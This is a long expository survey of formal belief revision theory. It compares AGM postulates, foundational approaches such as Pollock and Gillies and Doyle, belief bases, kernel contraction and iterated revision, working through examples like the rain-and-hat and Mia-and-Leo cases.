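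The vacuity postulate requires an agent to keep all its beliefs when it learns something consistent with them. Suppose an agent believes a wall is red because it looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. This is a counterexample to vacuity. The new information undercuts the agent's reason for the belief but is consistent with the wall being red, so an AGM agent with no previous opinion about the lighting must keep the belief. Learning that a weather report is old is also an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the reason for believing the forecast without contradicting it.

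Pollock and Gillies represent the agent's state by an inference graph, which contains the agent's perceptions, the conclusions drawn from them, and links showing which conclusions support or defeat which others. Perceptions and rules of inference have strengths between 0 and 1, and an argument is as strong as its weakest part. The computer program OSCAR implements the theory.

The graph includes defeated conclusions because they can still affect what the agent should believe. Suppose Smith and Jones, who are equally reliable, each say that the other is a liar. The agent should accept neither accusation. If Smith then says that it is raining, the agent should not accept Smith's word, even though the agent does not believe that Smith is a liar.

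This case has the same structure as Doyle's pair of reasons with two legal states. Either Smith is a liar and Jones is not, or the reverse, and the agent has support for the rain only in the second case. Doyle's program would choose one state. Pollock and Gillies accept only conclusions that are undefeated under every consistent way of assigning defeat, so their agent has no opinion about the rain. The difference resembles the one between keeping a single remainder and keeping only what several remainders share.

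### Why K * φ may have no definite value

Pollock and Gillies also argue that AGM revision is ill-defined. Let K contain everything that the agent's perceptions would justify if they did all possible reasoning. Since K already includes the results of all that reasoning, the agent can learn something new only by perceiving something. But a perception is not a sentence in K. What, then, does it mean to revise K by φ? They consider several answers:

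- **The agent has a perception of φ.** This conflicts with success. Someone who seems to see pink elephants, but knows that they are hallucinating, should not believe that there are pink elephants nearby.
- **The agent has a perception of φ that nothing defeats.** Success now holds, but K * φ is undefined whenever K contains an undercutting defeater for the inference to φ.
- **The agent acquires some evidence or other that justifies φ.** Different evidence for φ can justify different further beliefs, so there is no single result.
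- **The agent keeps what all the minimal ways of justifying φ have in common.** This removes far too much. Take any belief ψ that is not a logical truth. One way to justify φ is to have evidence that ψ is false, together with evidence that φ is true if ψ is false. The agent who learns φ in this way gives up ψ, so ψ is not among the common beliefs.

They conclude that the input must be a whole argument, starting from perceptions. Even then, K and the argument do not determine the result, because two agents may both believe ¬φ, one on strong evidence and the other on weak. A moderately strong argument for φ should persuade only the agent with weak evidence. The agent's state must therefore be the inference graph, and revision consists of adding the new argument to the graph and recalculating which conclusions are undefeated.

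They do preserve a restricted form of vacuity. If the new argument does not let the agent construct any new defeater for an earlier conclusion, the agent keeps everything they believed. Consistency alone does not guarantee this, as the red lamp example shows.

Their objection extends to the Harper identity, which says that an agent who gives up r keeps only the old beliefs that would survive learning ¬r. But the argument for ¬r might undercut some belief that never depended on r, and the agent would then lose that belief for no reason.

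### How far an AGM reply can go

A defender of AGM can answer much of this criticism. *Belief Revision I* (2013) describes a version of the theory in which a belief set and an entrenchment ordering together represent the agent. Two agents with the same beliefs but evidence of different strengths can have different orderings, and so revise their beliefs differently.

The pink elephants are not a counterexample to success if, as Freund and Lehmann hold, the theory applies only after the agent has decided to trust the input. An agent who knows that they are hallucinating should revise by "I seem to see pink elephants". If it matters how the agent learned φ, the input can include that information, as in Stalnaker's defence of the postulates. This makes the value of K * φ much less indefinite, but the theory then doesn't cover how the agent gets from the perception to the input.

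Undercutting defeaters are harder to handle, because vacuity applies whatever ordering the agent has. The defender has to claim that anyone who believes the wall is red because it looks red also believes the lighting is normal. News of the red lamp then contradicts K, so the agent can give up the belief about the wall in the same revision.

This is plausible for lamps, but an inference can go wrong in countless ways, most of which the agent has never considered. The defence requires the agent to have ruled out all of them in advance. On Levi's reading of belief sets, the agent would be committed to treating none of them as a serious possibility. That seems a much larger commitment than people make when they believe what they see.

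Adding reasons to AGM without changing its principles does not solve the problem. In *Revisable Justified Belief*, Baltag, Renne and Smets (2015) develop a logic in which the agent has a term for each belief it would hold after a revision, spelling out step by step how it derives that belief. They prove that the theorems of this logic correspond exactly to those of an existing logic of conditional belief, which they treat as a version of AGM.

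The existing logic has an axiom that includes vacuity as a special case. If the agent would not believe ¬φ after revising by ψ, then whatever they would believe after revising by ψ, they would also believe after revising by ψ ∧ φ. The exact correspondence carries this axiom over, so the agent who learns about the red lamp must still believe that the wall is red, and now has a recorded justification for it. Baltag and colleagues show that a theory can record reasons and keep AGM's principles, but the reasons explain the beliefs that survive a revision without affecting which ones survive.

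Pollock and Gillies's alternative needs a list of acceptable inference rules, with their defeaters and strengths, before it can determine what anyone should believe. The AGM postulates apply even when nobody has written down an agent's arguments, which is useful when only the beliefs are known. The objection is strongest against vacuity as a requirement on every rational agent, and weaker against AGM as a theory of agents who have already worked out what their evidence supports and undercuts.

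### Belief bases

A belief base B is a set of sentences, usually finite, that need not contain its own logical consequences. The agent believes everything in Cn(B), but only the members of B have independent standing. For example, someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* also believes that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent believes the disjunction only because it follows from the belief about Shakespeare, and should give up both together. Many authors treat bases as the formal counterpart of the foundations approach, although members of a base need not be foundations in the epistemologist's sense.

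The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with two people, Abe and Bob. Let p be "the Liberal Party will support the proposal to subsidise the steel industry", and q "Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it". Abe's base is {p, q} and Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}. Both bases have the same logical consequences, so Abe and Bob agree on every statement built from p and q.

Then both learn ¬p. Abe gives up p and keeps q, so his new base is {¬p, q}, and he still expects Ms Smith to vote for the proposal. Bob gives up p and keeps p ↔ q, so his new base is {¬p, p ↔ q}, and he concludes that she will not.

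The rain-and-hat example works in the same way. Each of these bases has Cn(r ∧ h) as its set of consequences:

| Base | Beliefs after giving up r | Beliefs after learning ¬r |
|---|---|---|
| {r, h} | Cn(h) | Cn(¬r ∧ h) |
| {r, r ↔ h} | Cn(r ↔ h) | Cn(¬r ∧ ¬h) |
| {r, r → h} | Cn(r → h) | Cn(¬r) |
| {r ∧ h} | Cn(∅) | Cn(¬r) |

The base {r, h} suits an agent who saw that Oscar was wearing his hat, and {r, r → h} suits one who inferred it from the rain. The base {r ∧ h} might belong to someone who received the single message "It's raining and Oscar is wearing his hat" and will trust either all of it or none.

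AGM can also represent Abe and Bob, by giving them the same belief set but different selection mechanisms. Abe's gives priority to q over p ↔ q, and Bob's does the opposite. The same method works for the first three bases in the table but fails for {r ∧ h}, because an AGM agent who gives up r must keep r → h. Theorems about the contractions that bases generate make the relation to AGM exact.

The table also shows the main drawback of using bases, which is that splitting r ∧ h into r and h changes what the agent keeps after contraction, even though it does not change what they believed beforehand. This difference is useful if the conjunction records that both claims came from the same source, but arbitrary if someone just happened to write the beliefs down that way. The quality of the result therefore depends on the choice of sentences, as it does in Dalal's distance method.

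### Partial meet contraction on a base

Partial meet contraction works on bases as it does on belief sets, with B in place of K. The remainders must not imply φ, and it is not enough that they do not contain it. For example, if B is {r, r ∧ h, r ∨ h, r ↔ h}, the remainders by r are {r ∨ h} and {r ↔ h}, because r ∨ h and r ↔ h together imply r. As before, the agent keeps the sentences that the selected remainders share:

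B ÷ φ = ⋂ γ(B ⊥ φ)

*On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) credits Hansson with a 1992 theorem that characterises these operations. In the encyclopedia's formulation, an operation on a base is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies four postulates:

- **Success:** if φ is not a tautology, B ÷ φ does not imply φ.
- **Inclusion:** B ÷ φ ⊆ B.
- **Relevance:** if ψ is in B but not in B ÷ φ, there is a set B′ such that B ÷ φ ⊆ B′ ⊆ B, B′ does not imply φ, and B′ ∪ {ψ} does imply φ.
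- **Uniformity:** if every subset of B that implies φ also implies ψ, and the reverse, then B ÷ φ = B ÷ ψ.

Relevance replaces recovery as the safeguard against needless losses. It lets the agent drop a basic belief only if restoring it, perhaps after restoring other dropped beliefs, would make the base imply φ. Uniformity requires the agent to treat φ and ψ alike if every subset of the base that implies one also implies the other. Someone whose base is {r ∧ h} must therefore make the same change whether they give up r or h.

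Partial meet contraction satisfies the postulates. Success and inclusion follow directly from the definition. For relevance, suppose the agent drops ψ. Then some selected remainder B′ lacks ψ. B′ includes B ÷ φ and is a maximal subset of B that does not imply φ, so adding ψ makes it imply φ. Uniformity holds because if exactly the same subsets of B imply two sentences, those sentences have the same remainders.

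Conversely, suppose an operation satisfies the postulates. As in the proof for belief sets, let the selection function choose every remainder that includes B ÷ φ. We need to show that every basic belief ψ missing from B ÷ φ is also missing from some selected remainder. By relevance, some set B′ includes B ÷ φ and does not imply φ, but would imply φ if we added ψ. We add members of B to B′ until any further addition would make it imply φ. The result is a remainder that includes B ÷ φ, so the function selects it, and it cannot contain ψ. Uniformity ensures that the selection depends only on the set of remainders.

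### Why recovery fails

An agent whose beliefs form a belief set must keep φ → ψ for every old belief ψ when giving up φ. A belief base need not contain these conditionals, so an agent who later accepts φ again may be unable to derive ψ again.

In Levi's coin example, let t be "somebody tossed the coin" and l "somebody tossed it and it landed heads", and let the base be {t, l}. Since l implies t, an agent who gives up t must also give up l, which leaves the base empty. If they add t again, the base is {t}, and they have no opinion about how the coin landed. The conditional t → l was in Cn({t, l}) only as a consequence of l, so the agent lost it when they gave up l.

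The same method distinguishes the two readers of the novel. If the reader without the inscription has the base {s, d}, giving up "Cleopatra had a child" (s ∨ d) empties it, and adding s ∨ d back restores neither s nor d. Because of the inscription, the other reader's base also contains (s ∨ d) → (s ∧ d). This sentence does not imply s ∨ d, so the reader keeps it, and adding s ∨ d back restores both s and d.

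Recovery still holds in cases where it seems right. For example, if Abe gives up p and later accepts it again, his base returns to {p, q}. But whether he regains his old beliefs depends on what remained in his base, and no postulate guarantees that he will.

### Kernel contraction

Partial meet contraction uses the maximal subsets of B that do not imply φ, whereas kernel contraction uses the minimal subsets that do. Each of these minimal subsets is called a φ-kernel and amounts to a minimal argument for φ, since none of its proper subsets implies φ. An incision function selects at least one sentence from every non-empty kernel, and the agent removes exactly the selected sentences, which leaves each of these arguments incomplete.

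*Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* (Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues, 2017) reports Hansson's 1994 theorem that an operation on a belief base is a kernel contraction exactly when it satisfies success, inclusion, core-retainment and uniformity. Core-retainment is relevance without the requirement that B′ include B ÷ φ. It lets the agent drop ψ if ψ contributes to some argument for φ, even if other removals have already broken that argument.

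Suppose an agent with the base {r, r ∨ h, r ↔ h} gives up r ∧ h. There are two kernels, {r, r ↔ h} and {r ∨ h, r ↔ h}. Removing r ↔ h alone breaks both, but an incision function may select r from the first and r ↔ h from the second, which leaves {r ∨ h}. No partial meet contraction gives this result, because the remainders are {r, r ∨ h} and {r ↔ h}, and the agent must end up with one of these or with their intersection, the empty set.

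Every partial meet contraction on a base is a kernel contraction, but this example shows that the reverse is false. It also shows that kernel contraction can be wasteful, since r is harmless once r ↔ h has been removed. The agent could also remove r ∨ h and r ↔ h, leaving {r}. They would still believe r ∨ h, because r implies it, but it would needlessly stop being a basic belief. Oveisi and colleagues describe a restricted version, saturated kernel contraction, that prevents this second kind of loss by requiring the agent to keep any basic belief that the contracted base still implies.

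Kernel and partial meet contraction are equivalent on a belief set if the result must be logically closed, because core-retainment then implies recovery. An agent whose beliefs form a belief set must therefore keep the conditionals with either method.

### Contradictions, repeated changes and undercutting

Belief bases can also distinguish between different inconsistent states, whereas AGM has only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence. For example, the bases {r, ¬r, h} and {r, ¬r, ¬h} are both inconsistent, but giving up r leaves {¬r, h} in the first case and {¬r, ¬h} in the second. An agent with a belief base can therefore accept new information first and resolve any contradiction afterwards. This order is useless with belief sets, because the contradiction makes the agent believe everything before it can choose what to remove.

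Hansson holds in *In defense of base contraction* (1992) that the most important advantage of belief bases is that they can account for repeated changes. After Abe learns ¬p, his new base {¬p, q} still records q as an independent belief, and this guides his next change. An agent who relies on an entrenchment ranking, by contrast, needs a new ranking after each change. When a later change leaves several remainders, Abe still needs preferences to choose among them. Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of base change is now mature enough to implement in real agents.

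But bases do not help with undercutting defeaters. Suppose the agent's base is {w, w → r}, where w means that there is a weather report of rain and r means that it is raining. The agent then learns o, that the report is a week old. The base does not imply ¬o, so base revision removes nothing, adds o, and leaves the agent believing that it is raining. This again follows from vacuity, which dropping recovery does not weaken. The agent could replace w → r with (w ∧ ¬o) → r, but would then have to believe that the report is not old to infer rain. Doyle's reason ({w}, {o}, r) lets the agent infer rain from the report as long as they do not believe it is old.

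## Whether the two approaches produce the same changes

Doyle's out-lists produce changes that Vacuity forbids, as in the old weather report example, so the full foundations approach does not always agree with AGM. Any proof that the two approaches match must therefore compare AGM with something simpler than Doyle's reasons.

Del Val (1994) makes the broadest claim in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Gärdenfors and Doyle had argued about the theories' merits but left open whether they were equivalent. Del Val also infers that two systems of default reasoning, in which people reach conclusions that further facts may overturn, represent the same consequence relations. In David Poole's system, an agent applies as many default rules as the facts allow, while in Yoav Shoham's, the agent believes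 whatever is true in the most preferred interpretations of the facts.

A belief base is simpler than a set of Doyle's reasons, and the proofs relating belief bases to AGM are short when the language is finite.

### From a ranking to a base

Take an agent with a consistent belief set K who revises by a faithful ordering. For each rank i, form a level sentence βᵢ that is true in exactly the interpretations at rank i or below. For the agent who thinks that Oscar dresses for the weather, these are the level sentences:

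| Rank | Interpretation at this rank | Level sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rain, hat on | r ∧ h |
| 1 | dry, hat off | r ↔ h |
| 2 | dry, hat on | r → h |
| 3 | rain, hat off | tautology |

The tautology makes no difference, so the base is {r ∧ h, r ↔ h, r → h}. To revise by φ, the agent keeps every base sentence that is consistent with φ and then adds φ. If the agent learns that the street is dry, they drop r ∧ h and keep the other two sentences, which together with ¬r imply that Oscar has left his hat off. The ranking gives the same result.

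The two methods always agree. Let i be the lowest rank at which φ is true in some interpretation. Every level sentence before βᵢ is inconsistent with φ, so the agent drops it. Since βᵢ is consistent with φ and implies all the later level sentences, the agent can keep βᵢ and all the later ones. The new belief set is Cn(βᵢ ∧ φ). Its interpretations are those at rank i or below in which φ is true. No interpretation below rank i makes φ true, so these are exactly min([φ]). If φ is contradictory, both methods give the whole language.

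By the ordering theorem, every AGM revision of a consistent belief set in a finite language therefore comes from some base.

### From a base to an ordering

Level sentences form a chain in which each implies the next. Most bases don't form such a chain, and there may be several largest subsets of the base that are consistent with an input φ. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision*, Nebel (1989) studied a method that database researchers already used for such cases. The agent finds all of these subsets, adds φ to each, and believes whatever follows from every one of the resulting sets.

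The database method differs slightly from partial meet revision of a base, in which the agent keeps only the sentences that the selected subsets share. Suppose the base is {r, h} and the input is ¬(r ∧ h). The largest consistent subsets, {r} and {h}, have no sentence in common, but both imply r ∨ h. With the database method, the agent concludes that exactly one of r and h is true. An agent who selects both subsets and keeps only shared sentences is left with just the input. This violates superexpansion, because revising the original base by ¬r would preserve h, but adding ¬r to the agent's remaining beliefs does not imply h. Whether base revision matches AGM therefore depends on how the agent combines the subsets.

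With the database method, any base yields an ordering of interpretations in which ω is at least as plausible as ω′ if ω makes true every base sentence that ω′ makes true. An agent who revises by φ then leaves open an interpretation of φ exactly when no other interpretation of φ is strictly more plausible. This holds because, if C is a largest subset of the base consistent with φ, an interpretation that makes φ and all of C true cannot make any other base sentence true, or C would not be a largest such subset. Conversely, the base sentences true in a most plausible interpretation of φ form a largest subset consistent with φ.

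We can also construct a base from any reflexive and transitive relation ≤ on the interpretations. For each interpretation ν, the base contains a sentence true in exactly the interpretations at least as plausible as ν. Then ω ≤ ω′ exactly when ω satisfies every base sentence that ω′ satisfies. The left-to-right direction follows from transitivity. For the converse, ω′ satisfies its own sentence by reflexivity, so ω satisfies it too, which means that ω ≤ ω′. Poole's defaults behave like the base sentences, and Shoham's preferences like the ordering.

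These orderings differ from faithful ones only in that some interpretations may be incomparable. Suppose the agent believes r, h and r → h separately, having seen the rain, heard about the hat from a neighbour, and noticed over the years that Oscar wears it in the rain. The base is {r, h, r → h}.

| Interpretation | Base sentences it makes true |
|---|---|
| rain, hat on | r, h, r → h |
| dry, hat on | h, r → h |
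| dry, hat off | r → h |
| rain, hat off | r |

"Dry, hat on" ranks above "dry, hat off", but "rain, hat off" is not comparable with either. If the agent learns ¬(r ∧ h), they leave open "dry, hat on" and "rain, hat off". Adding ¬h would then leave only "rain, hat off", so they would believe that it is raining. But if they learn ¬h directly, which already implies ¬(r ∧ h), they leave open both situations without the hat and have no opinion about the rain. The agent therefore violates subexpansion, the eighth postulate, as did the agent in the composers example.

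For K = Cn(r ∧ h), bases generate 19 revision functions, 13 of which are the AGM functions. In the other six, one of the three remaining interpretations is preferred to another, and the third is not comparable with either. So the two approaches differ here only in that bases allow violations of subexpansion. In larger languages, bases have an advantage over the interval orders of Booth and Varzinczak. With bases, someone can prefer being wrong about Bizet to being wrong about both Bizet and Satie without having to compare composers with painters.

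### One basic belief at a time

Is the violation a fault in the agent? In 1989 Nebel thought it difficult to find an example in which it led to obviously counterintuitive results. Nebel (1992), in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*, supplies one. You meet someone who is a parent, lives alone and wears a ring, and you accept three rules of equal importance:

- Parents are married.
- People who live alone are bachelors.
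- People who wear rings are married or dandies.

Bachelors are unmarried, so you must give up one of the first two rules. Either way you can keep the rule about rings, so you conclude that the person is married or a dandy. If you then learn that the person is not a dandy, you would expect to conclude that they are married. But you can now also keep the rule about living alone and drop the other two, so the database method leaves you without an opinion about whether they are married.

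The expected conclusion is attractive because it requires giving up one rule instead of two, and counting rules seems sensible if they are equally important. If you don't know how their importance compares, you are in the same position as the agent with the three composers.

Priorities among the basic beliefs remove the problem. Nebel gives the example of a suspect who says that he went swimming at the beach. You believe, from most to least important, that swimming at the beach in sunshine gives people a tan, that the sun was shining, and that the suspect went swimming. You then see that he has no tan. Starting from this observation, you go down the list and add each belief that is consistent with what you have accepted so far. You accept the rule about tans, accept that the sun was shining, reject the belief that he went swimming, and conclude that he lied.

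When no two basic beliefs share a level of importance, this procedure satisfies all eight postulates. If two interpretations differ on some basic beliefs, the one that makes the most important of those beliefs true ranks higher. This ordering is transitive and makes every pair of interpretations comparable. When several beliefs share a level, Nebel proves that the first seven postulates still hold, but subexpansion may not. An agent with a base therefore satisfies all eight postulates if it ranks its basic beliefs strictly, or if the ties that remain happen not to violate subexpansion.

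### Why contraction breaks the match

Mia saw the rain through a window and heard about Oscar's hat from a neighbour, so her base is {r, h}. Leo received a single message, "It's raining and Oscar is wearing his hat", which he trusts entirely or not at all. A colleague also told him that at least one of the two claims is true, so his base is {r ∧ h, r ∨ h}.

Mia and Leo both rank "rain, hat on" first, "rain, hat off" and "dry, hat on" next, and "dry, hat off" last. The middle two are incomparable for Mia and tied for Leo, but neither Mia nor Leo can rule out one in favour of the other. They therefore respond alike to every new piece of information. For example, if they see a dry street, both conclude that Oscar is wearing his hat.

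Mia and Leo end up with different beliefs if they merely stop believing that it is raining. Mia keeps h, but Leo has to drop r ∧ h, so he keeps only r ∨ h and has no opinion about the hat.

Mia adds the interpretation "dry, hat on" to those she considers possible, while Leo adds both "dry, hat on" and "rain, hat off". AGM contraction by r never adds "rain, hat off", because r is true in it. If both now add ¬r, they rule out every interpretation with rain and end up with the same beliefs. If Leo instead adds r back, "rain, hat off" remains possible and he does not regain his belief about the hat, so recovery fails.

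Two methods can produce identical revisions even if only one of them satisfies recovery. An agent who gives up φ and then adds ¬φ discards every interpretation in which φ is true, so the result doesn't depend on which of those interpretations the contraction allowed. Recovery restricts only those interpretations.

Nebel repairs base contraction by adding the sentence "if φ, then everything in the base" to the result. For Leo this is r → (r ∧ h), which together with r ∨ h gives him h, as AGM does. Nebel proves that the repair restores recovery and leaves revision unchanged. The repaired operation is also a partial meet contraction on the whole belief set, with a selection function that picks the remainders preserving as much of the base as possible. In a finite language, each remainder of K by φ adds one interpretation in which φ is false, and the base sentences it preserves are those true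 in that interpretation, so picking the best remainders is the same as picking the unbeaten interpretations of ¬φ in the ordering that the base generates.

Database researchers had noticed that their method becomes full meet revision when applied to an entire belief set, and had concluded that a theory of belief sets could not describe it. The selection function makes such a description possible. But the repair leaves Leo believing "if it is raining, Oscar is wearing his hat", for which his only evidence was a message he no longer trusts. This is the same kind of conditional as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". Nebel defends recovery because a database user may want to undo a contraction, which is a good reason to keep a copy of the old database but a poor reason for Leo to believe the conditional.

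Without the repair, the contractions that bases produce need postulates of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a set that characterises those generated by partial meet contraction on a finite base for a consistent K. It retains closure, success, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality, and puts three conditions in the place of recovery:

- **Finitude:** there is a finite set X such that every result K ÷ φ is Cn(X′) for some X′ ⊆ X.
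- **Symmetry:** if every result K ÷ χ implies φ exactly when it implies ψ, then K ÷ φ = K ÷ ψ.
- **Conservativity:** if K ÷ ψ is not included in K ÷ φ, then for some χ, K ÷ χ includes K ÷ φ and does not imply φ, but K ÷ χ and K ÷ ψ together do imply φ.

The last condition limits unnecessary losses. Suppose the agent loses something when giving up φ that they would keep when giving up ψ. Then what they would keep when giving up ψ must help to bring φ back.

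### Whether matching results make the reasons match

Nebel argues that a theory of belief change does not need to treat reasons as primitive, because the right contraction produces the effects of tracking them. Suppose someone believes that a device is working and that, if it is working, its output is five volts. If they learn that the device is broken, they should give up the belief about the voltage. AGM allows this provided the selection function favours the conditional over the belief about the voltage.

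But defining that selection function requires knowing which beliefs are basic. The theorem shows that AGM can represent the effects of reasons, though the reasons themselves must come from outside AGM.

The construction of level sentences also doesn't show that every AGM agent implicitly has reasons. The agent with the base {r ∧ h, r ↔ h, r → h} may have seen the rain and inferred the hat from what they know of Oscar. In that case they inferred r ∧ h, but the construction lists it as basic. It would produce the same list for an agent with the same ranking but quite different evidence.

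If someone asks Mia and Leo why they think that Oscar is wearing his hat, Mia will mention the neighbour and Leo will mention the message. Nobody could discover this difference by watching how they respond to a single piece of new information. A coherence theorist can fairly say that such a response depends only on the ordering, but this does not show that Mia and Leo have the same reasons.

Mia's and Leo's bases yield the same beliefs after any first revision, but they can yield different beliefs after a second. After seeing the dry street, Mia has the base {h, ¬r} and Leo has {r ∨ h, ¬r}. Both now believe that it is not raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. Then they discover that the street was covered and that it is raining after all. Mia replaces ¬r with r and again believes r ∧ h. Leo makes the same replacement and is left with {r ∨ h, r}, which implies neither h nor ¬h, so he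 no longer has a belief about whether Oscar is wearing his hat.

### Revising twice

AGM does not determine which of them is right, because its postulates leave open how the ordering changes. Theorists of repeated revision therefore apply the postulates to an epistemic state, which includes both the agent's current beliefs and their dispositions to revise them. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* explains that the reformulated postulates fix only the lowest level of the new ordering.

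In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for successive revisions. K * φ * ψ stands for what the agent believes after revising K by φ and then by ψ.

| Postulate | Condition | Requirement on the new ordering |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If ψ implies φ, then K * φ * ψ = K * ψ | Interpretations in which φ is true keep their order among themselves |
| DP2 | If ψ implies ¬φ, then K * φ * ψ = K * ψ | Interpretations in which φ is false keep their order among themselves |
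| DP3 | If φ ∈ K * ψ, then φ ∈ K * φ * ψ | A φ-interpretation strictly more plausible than a ¬φ-interpretation remains so |
| DP4 | If ¬φ ∉ K * ψ, then ¬φ ∉ K * φ * ψ | A φ-interpretation at least as plausible as a ¬φ-interpretation remains so |

DP1 makes earlier information redundant when later information is more specific. DP2 cancels the effect of earlier information when later information contradicts it. DP3 and DP4 prevent an agent from holding a claim less firmly because they have learned it.

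In the case of the covered street, the agents learned ¬r and then r, so DP2 requires them to believe what they would have believed on learning r alone, which is r ∧ h. Mia does, but Leo does not. The requirement seems right here, since Leo distrusted the message only because the street was dry. Doyle's system could also reach r ∧ h, as Mia's ordering does, because it keeps a defeated reason and can use it again. Leo's base revision permanently deleted the message.

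DP2 is less convincing in other cases. Suppose an agent with no opinions, who finds all four situations equally plausible, learns r ∧ h and then ¬r. Since ¬r contradicts r ∧ h, under DP2 the agent must end up with no opinion about the hat. This is sensible if r ∧ h arrived as one message, trusted entirely or not at all. But if r ∧ h combined reports from two independent witnesses, the agent should keep h. DP2 cannot distinguish the two cases because the input is the same sentence in both.

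The agent who thinks that Oscar dresses for the weather ranks four situations from most to least plausible: "rain, hat on", "dry, hat off", "dry, hat on", "rain, hat off". They see that the street is dry and conclude that Oscar has left his hat off. AGM allows 13 orderings for this new belief set. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates allow only three, because they keep "rain, hat off" last and leave open only whether "rain, hat on" is more plausible than "dry, hat on", less plausible, or equally plausible.

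Then Oscar walks past in his hat:

| Order after seeing the dry street | Belief after seeing the hat |
|---|---|
| dry, hat off; rain, hat on; dry, hat on; rain, hat off | it is raining |
| dry, hat off; the two situations with the hat tied; rain, hat off | no opinion about the rain |
| dry, hat off; dry, hat on; rain, hat on; rain, hat off | it is dry |

The top row comes from natural revision, proposed by Craig Boutilier. The agent moves the most plausible interpretations of the input to the bottom of the ordering and leaves the rest of the ordering unchanged. This is the smallest change to the ordering, and it makes the agent forget that the street is dry, which they have just seen. The middle row is what the database method gives for the level-sentence base. After the first revision, that base is {r ↔ h, r → h, ¬r}, and the agent cannot keep both r ↔ h and ¬r after seeing the hat.

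The bottom row comes from moderate revision, in which the agent ranks every interpretation that satisfies the input above every other interpretation and keeps the old order within each group. An agent with a strictly ranked base can do the same by putting each new sentence at the top of the list. In the example, the list becomes ¬r, r → h, r ↔ h, r ∧ h. On seeing the hat, the agent accepts ¬r and r → h and rejects the rest, so they still believe that it is dry. *Information Structures in Belief Revision* treats moderate revision as one of the coherentist changes that operations on prioritised databases can represent. The two approaches can therefore produce the same changes through any number of revisions if they update their priorities by corresponding rules, though neither AGM nor the Darwiche–Pearl postulates require this.

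The bottom row is surely the right answer for most people who have seen a dry street and then a man in a hat, since they saw both and neither observation casts doubt on the other. An additional postulate by Abhaya Nayak, Maurice Pagnucco and Pavlos Peppas gives this answer by having the agent treat two compatible inputs as a single conjunction. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several attempts to stop the Darwiche–Pearl postulates from permitting counterintuitive results. The postulate is too strong as a general rule, because the later of two compatible observations can still undermine the earlier one.

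The Levi and Harper identities pair AGM revisions with AGM contractions one to one for a single change, but not for repeated changes. Konieczny and Pérez prove that there are more operators for repeated revision than for repeated contraction. Some repeated revisions therefore have no counterpart among contractions, and a general Levi identity for repeated change cannot be expected. They take this to suggest that revision is the more basic operation when changes repeat.

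### When the reasons change and the beliefs do not

Gärdenfors hoped to use the entrenchment ordering to determine which beliefs justify which. Doyle objects that the ordering would then have to change at least as often as the agent's justifications do, a difficulty that arises even before the agent changes a belief.

Suppose the agent believes that Oscar is wearing his hat (h) only because it is raining (r), and a neighbour then reports seeing Oscar in his hat. The agent already believed h, so the belief set stays the same. But if the agent later gives up r, they should now keep h, so the plausibility ordering must change to rank "dry, hat on" above "dry, hat off". The Darwiche–Pearl postulates permit this change but don't require it, and natural revision leaves the ordering as it was. In Doyle's approach, the agent records the report as a new reason for h.

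A new inference can have the same effect without any new information from outside, which leaves a revision function with no input sentence to work on. Doyle expects it to be more natural to store and update reasons, and to compute orderings from them when the agent needs one. This is persuasive for agents who can say what they have just inferred, but an agent who has forgotten their reasons may have only the ordering left.

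In *Two Representations for Iterative Non-prioritized Change*, Bochman objects that AGM and belief bases both discard information in one change that the agent needs for the next. In an example adapted from Hansson, two equally reliable friends tell a student that Niamey is a Nigerian town (a) and that Niamey has a university (b). She then has to retract the belief that it is a university town in Nigeria, a ∧ b. If she keeps only the sentences that the bases {a} and {b} share, her new base is empty. With AGM she can keep a ∨ b. If she next has to give up a, Bochman thinks she should come to believe b. But in AGM she has already stopped believing a, so contracting by a changes nothing and she still does not believe b.

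Bochman describes the second step as evidence that rules out a. If the student learns that a is false, AGM handles the case well, because ¬a and a ∨ b together imply b. The objection succeeds if she only discovers that the first friend was guessing. That isn't evidence against a, so she has no new sentence to revise by, but the second friend's report now has no competing report.

The proposed remedy is for her to remember both alternatives, {a} and {b}, and to believe only what they have in common until she can eliminate one. Bochman calls such a collection of bases a flock, a term from earlier database research. Flocks belong to a general theory that treats AGM and base models as special cases of one structure, consisting of a set of candidate belief states, a preference relation among them, and a belief set for each. AGM defines the preferences over the largest subtheories of K, while the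 base approach defines them over the theories generated by subsets of the base. In 1999 and 2000, Bochman developed a foundational approach to belief change from a simpler version of this structure, but later judged it flawed because it did not represent expansion adequately. The general theory allows both sorts of preference, but this does not by itself show that each approach can reproduce the other's results.

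Rott suggests representing a belief state by a function that returns a belief set for each sequence of inputs. Mia's and Leo's functions return the same belief sets for sequences of length one but different ones for longer sequences, so on this proposal they were in different belief states from the start.

### A unique next state

Because the Darwiche–Pearl postulates often allow several orderings, two agents can start with the same beliefs, receive the same information and still come to hold different beliefs. Meng and colleagues consider this a practical danger for computer agents that manage a city's traffic together, and look for rules that completely determine the next state.

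A belief algebra represents beliefs by comparing sets of interpretations instead of single ones. U ≫ V means that the agent finds the situations in U, taken together, more believable than those in V, where U and V do not overlap. Every faithful ordering yields such an algebra if we let U ≫ V hold whenever some member of U is strictly more plausible than every member of V. But an algebra can also express less than an ordering. An agent can find the two dry situations together more believable than the two rainy ones without ranking any particular dry situation above any particular rainy one.

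Meng and colleagues represent both the agent's current state and the new evidence as belief algebras. They prove that their postulates, which include an upper bound on what the revised algebra may contain, determine exactly one result for each pair of state and evidence. That result is also a belief algebra, so the agent can use it for the next revision.

This uniqueness requires a more detailed input. In AGM, the input is only the sentence ¬r, whereas here someone must also decide how the evidence compares every relevant set of situations. The theorem determines what to do with that information once the agent has it, but not how to work out, for example, how far a neighbour's report should count against what the agent saw through the window. An account based on reasons was meant to cover that kind of question. Meng and colleagues want agents who begin in agreement to stay in agreement, and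 any fixed rule that all the agents follow would achieve this. They do not present their operator as the only rational one.

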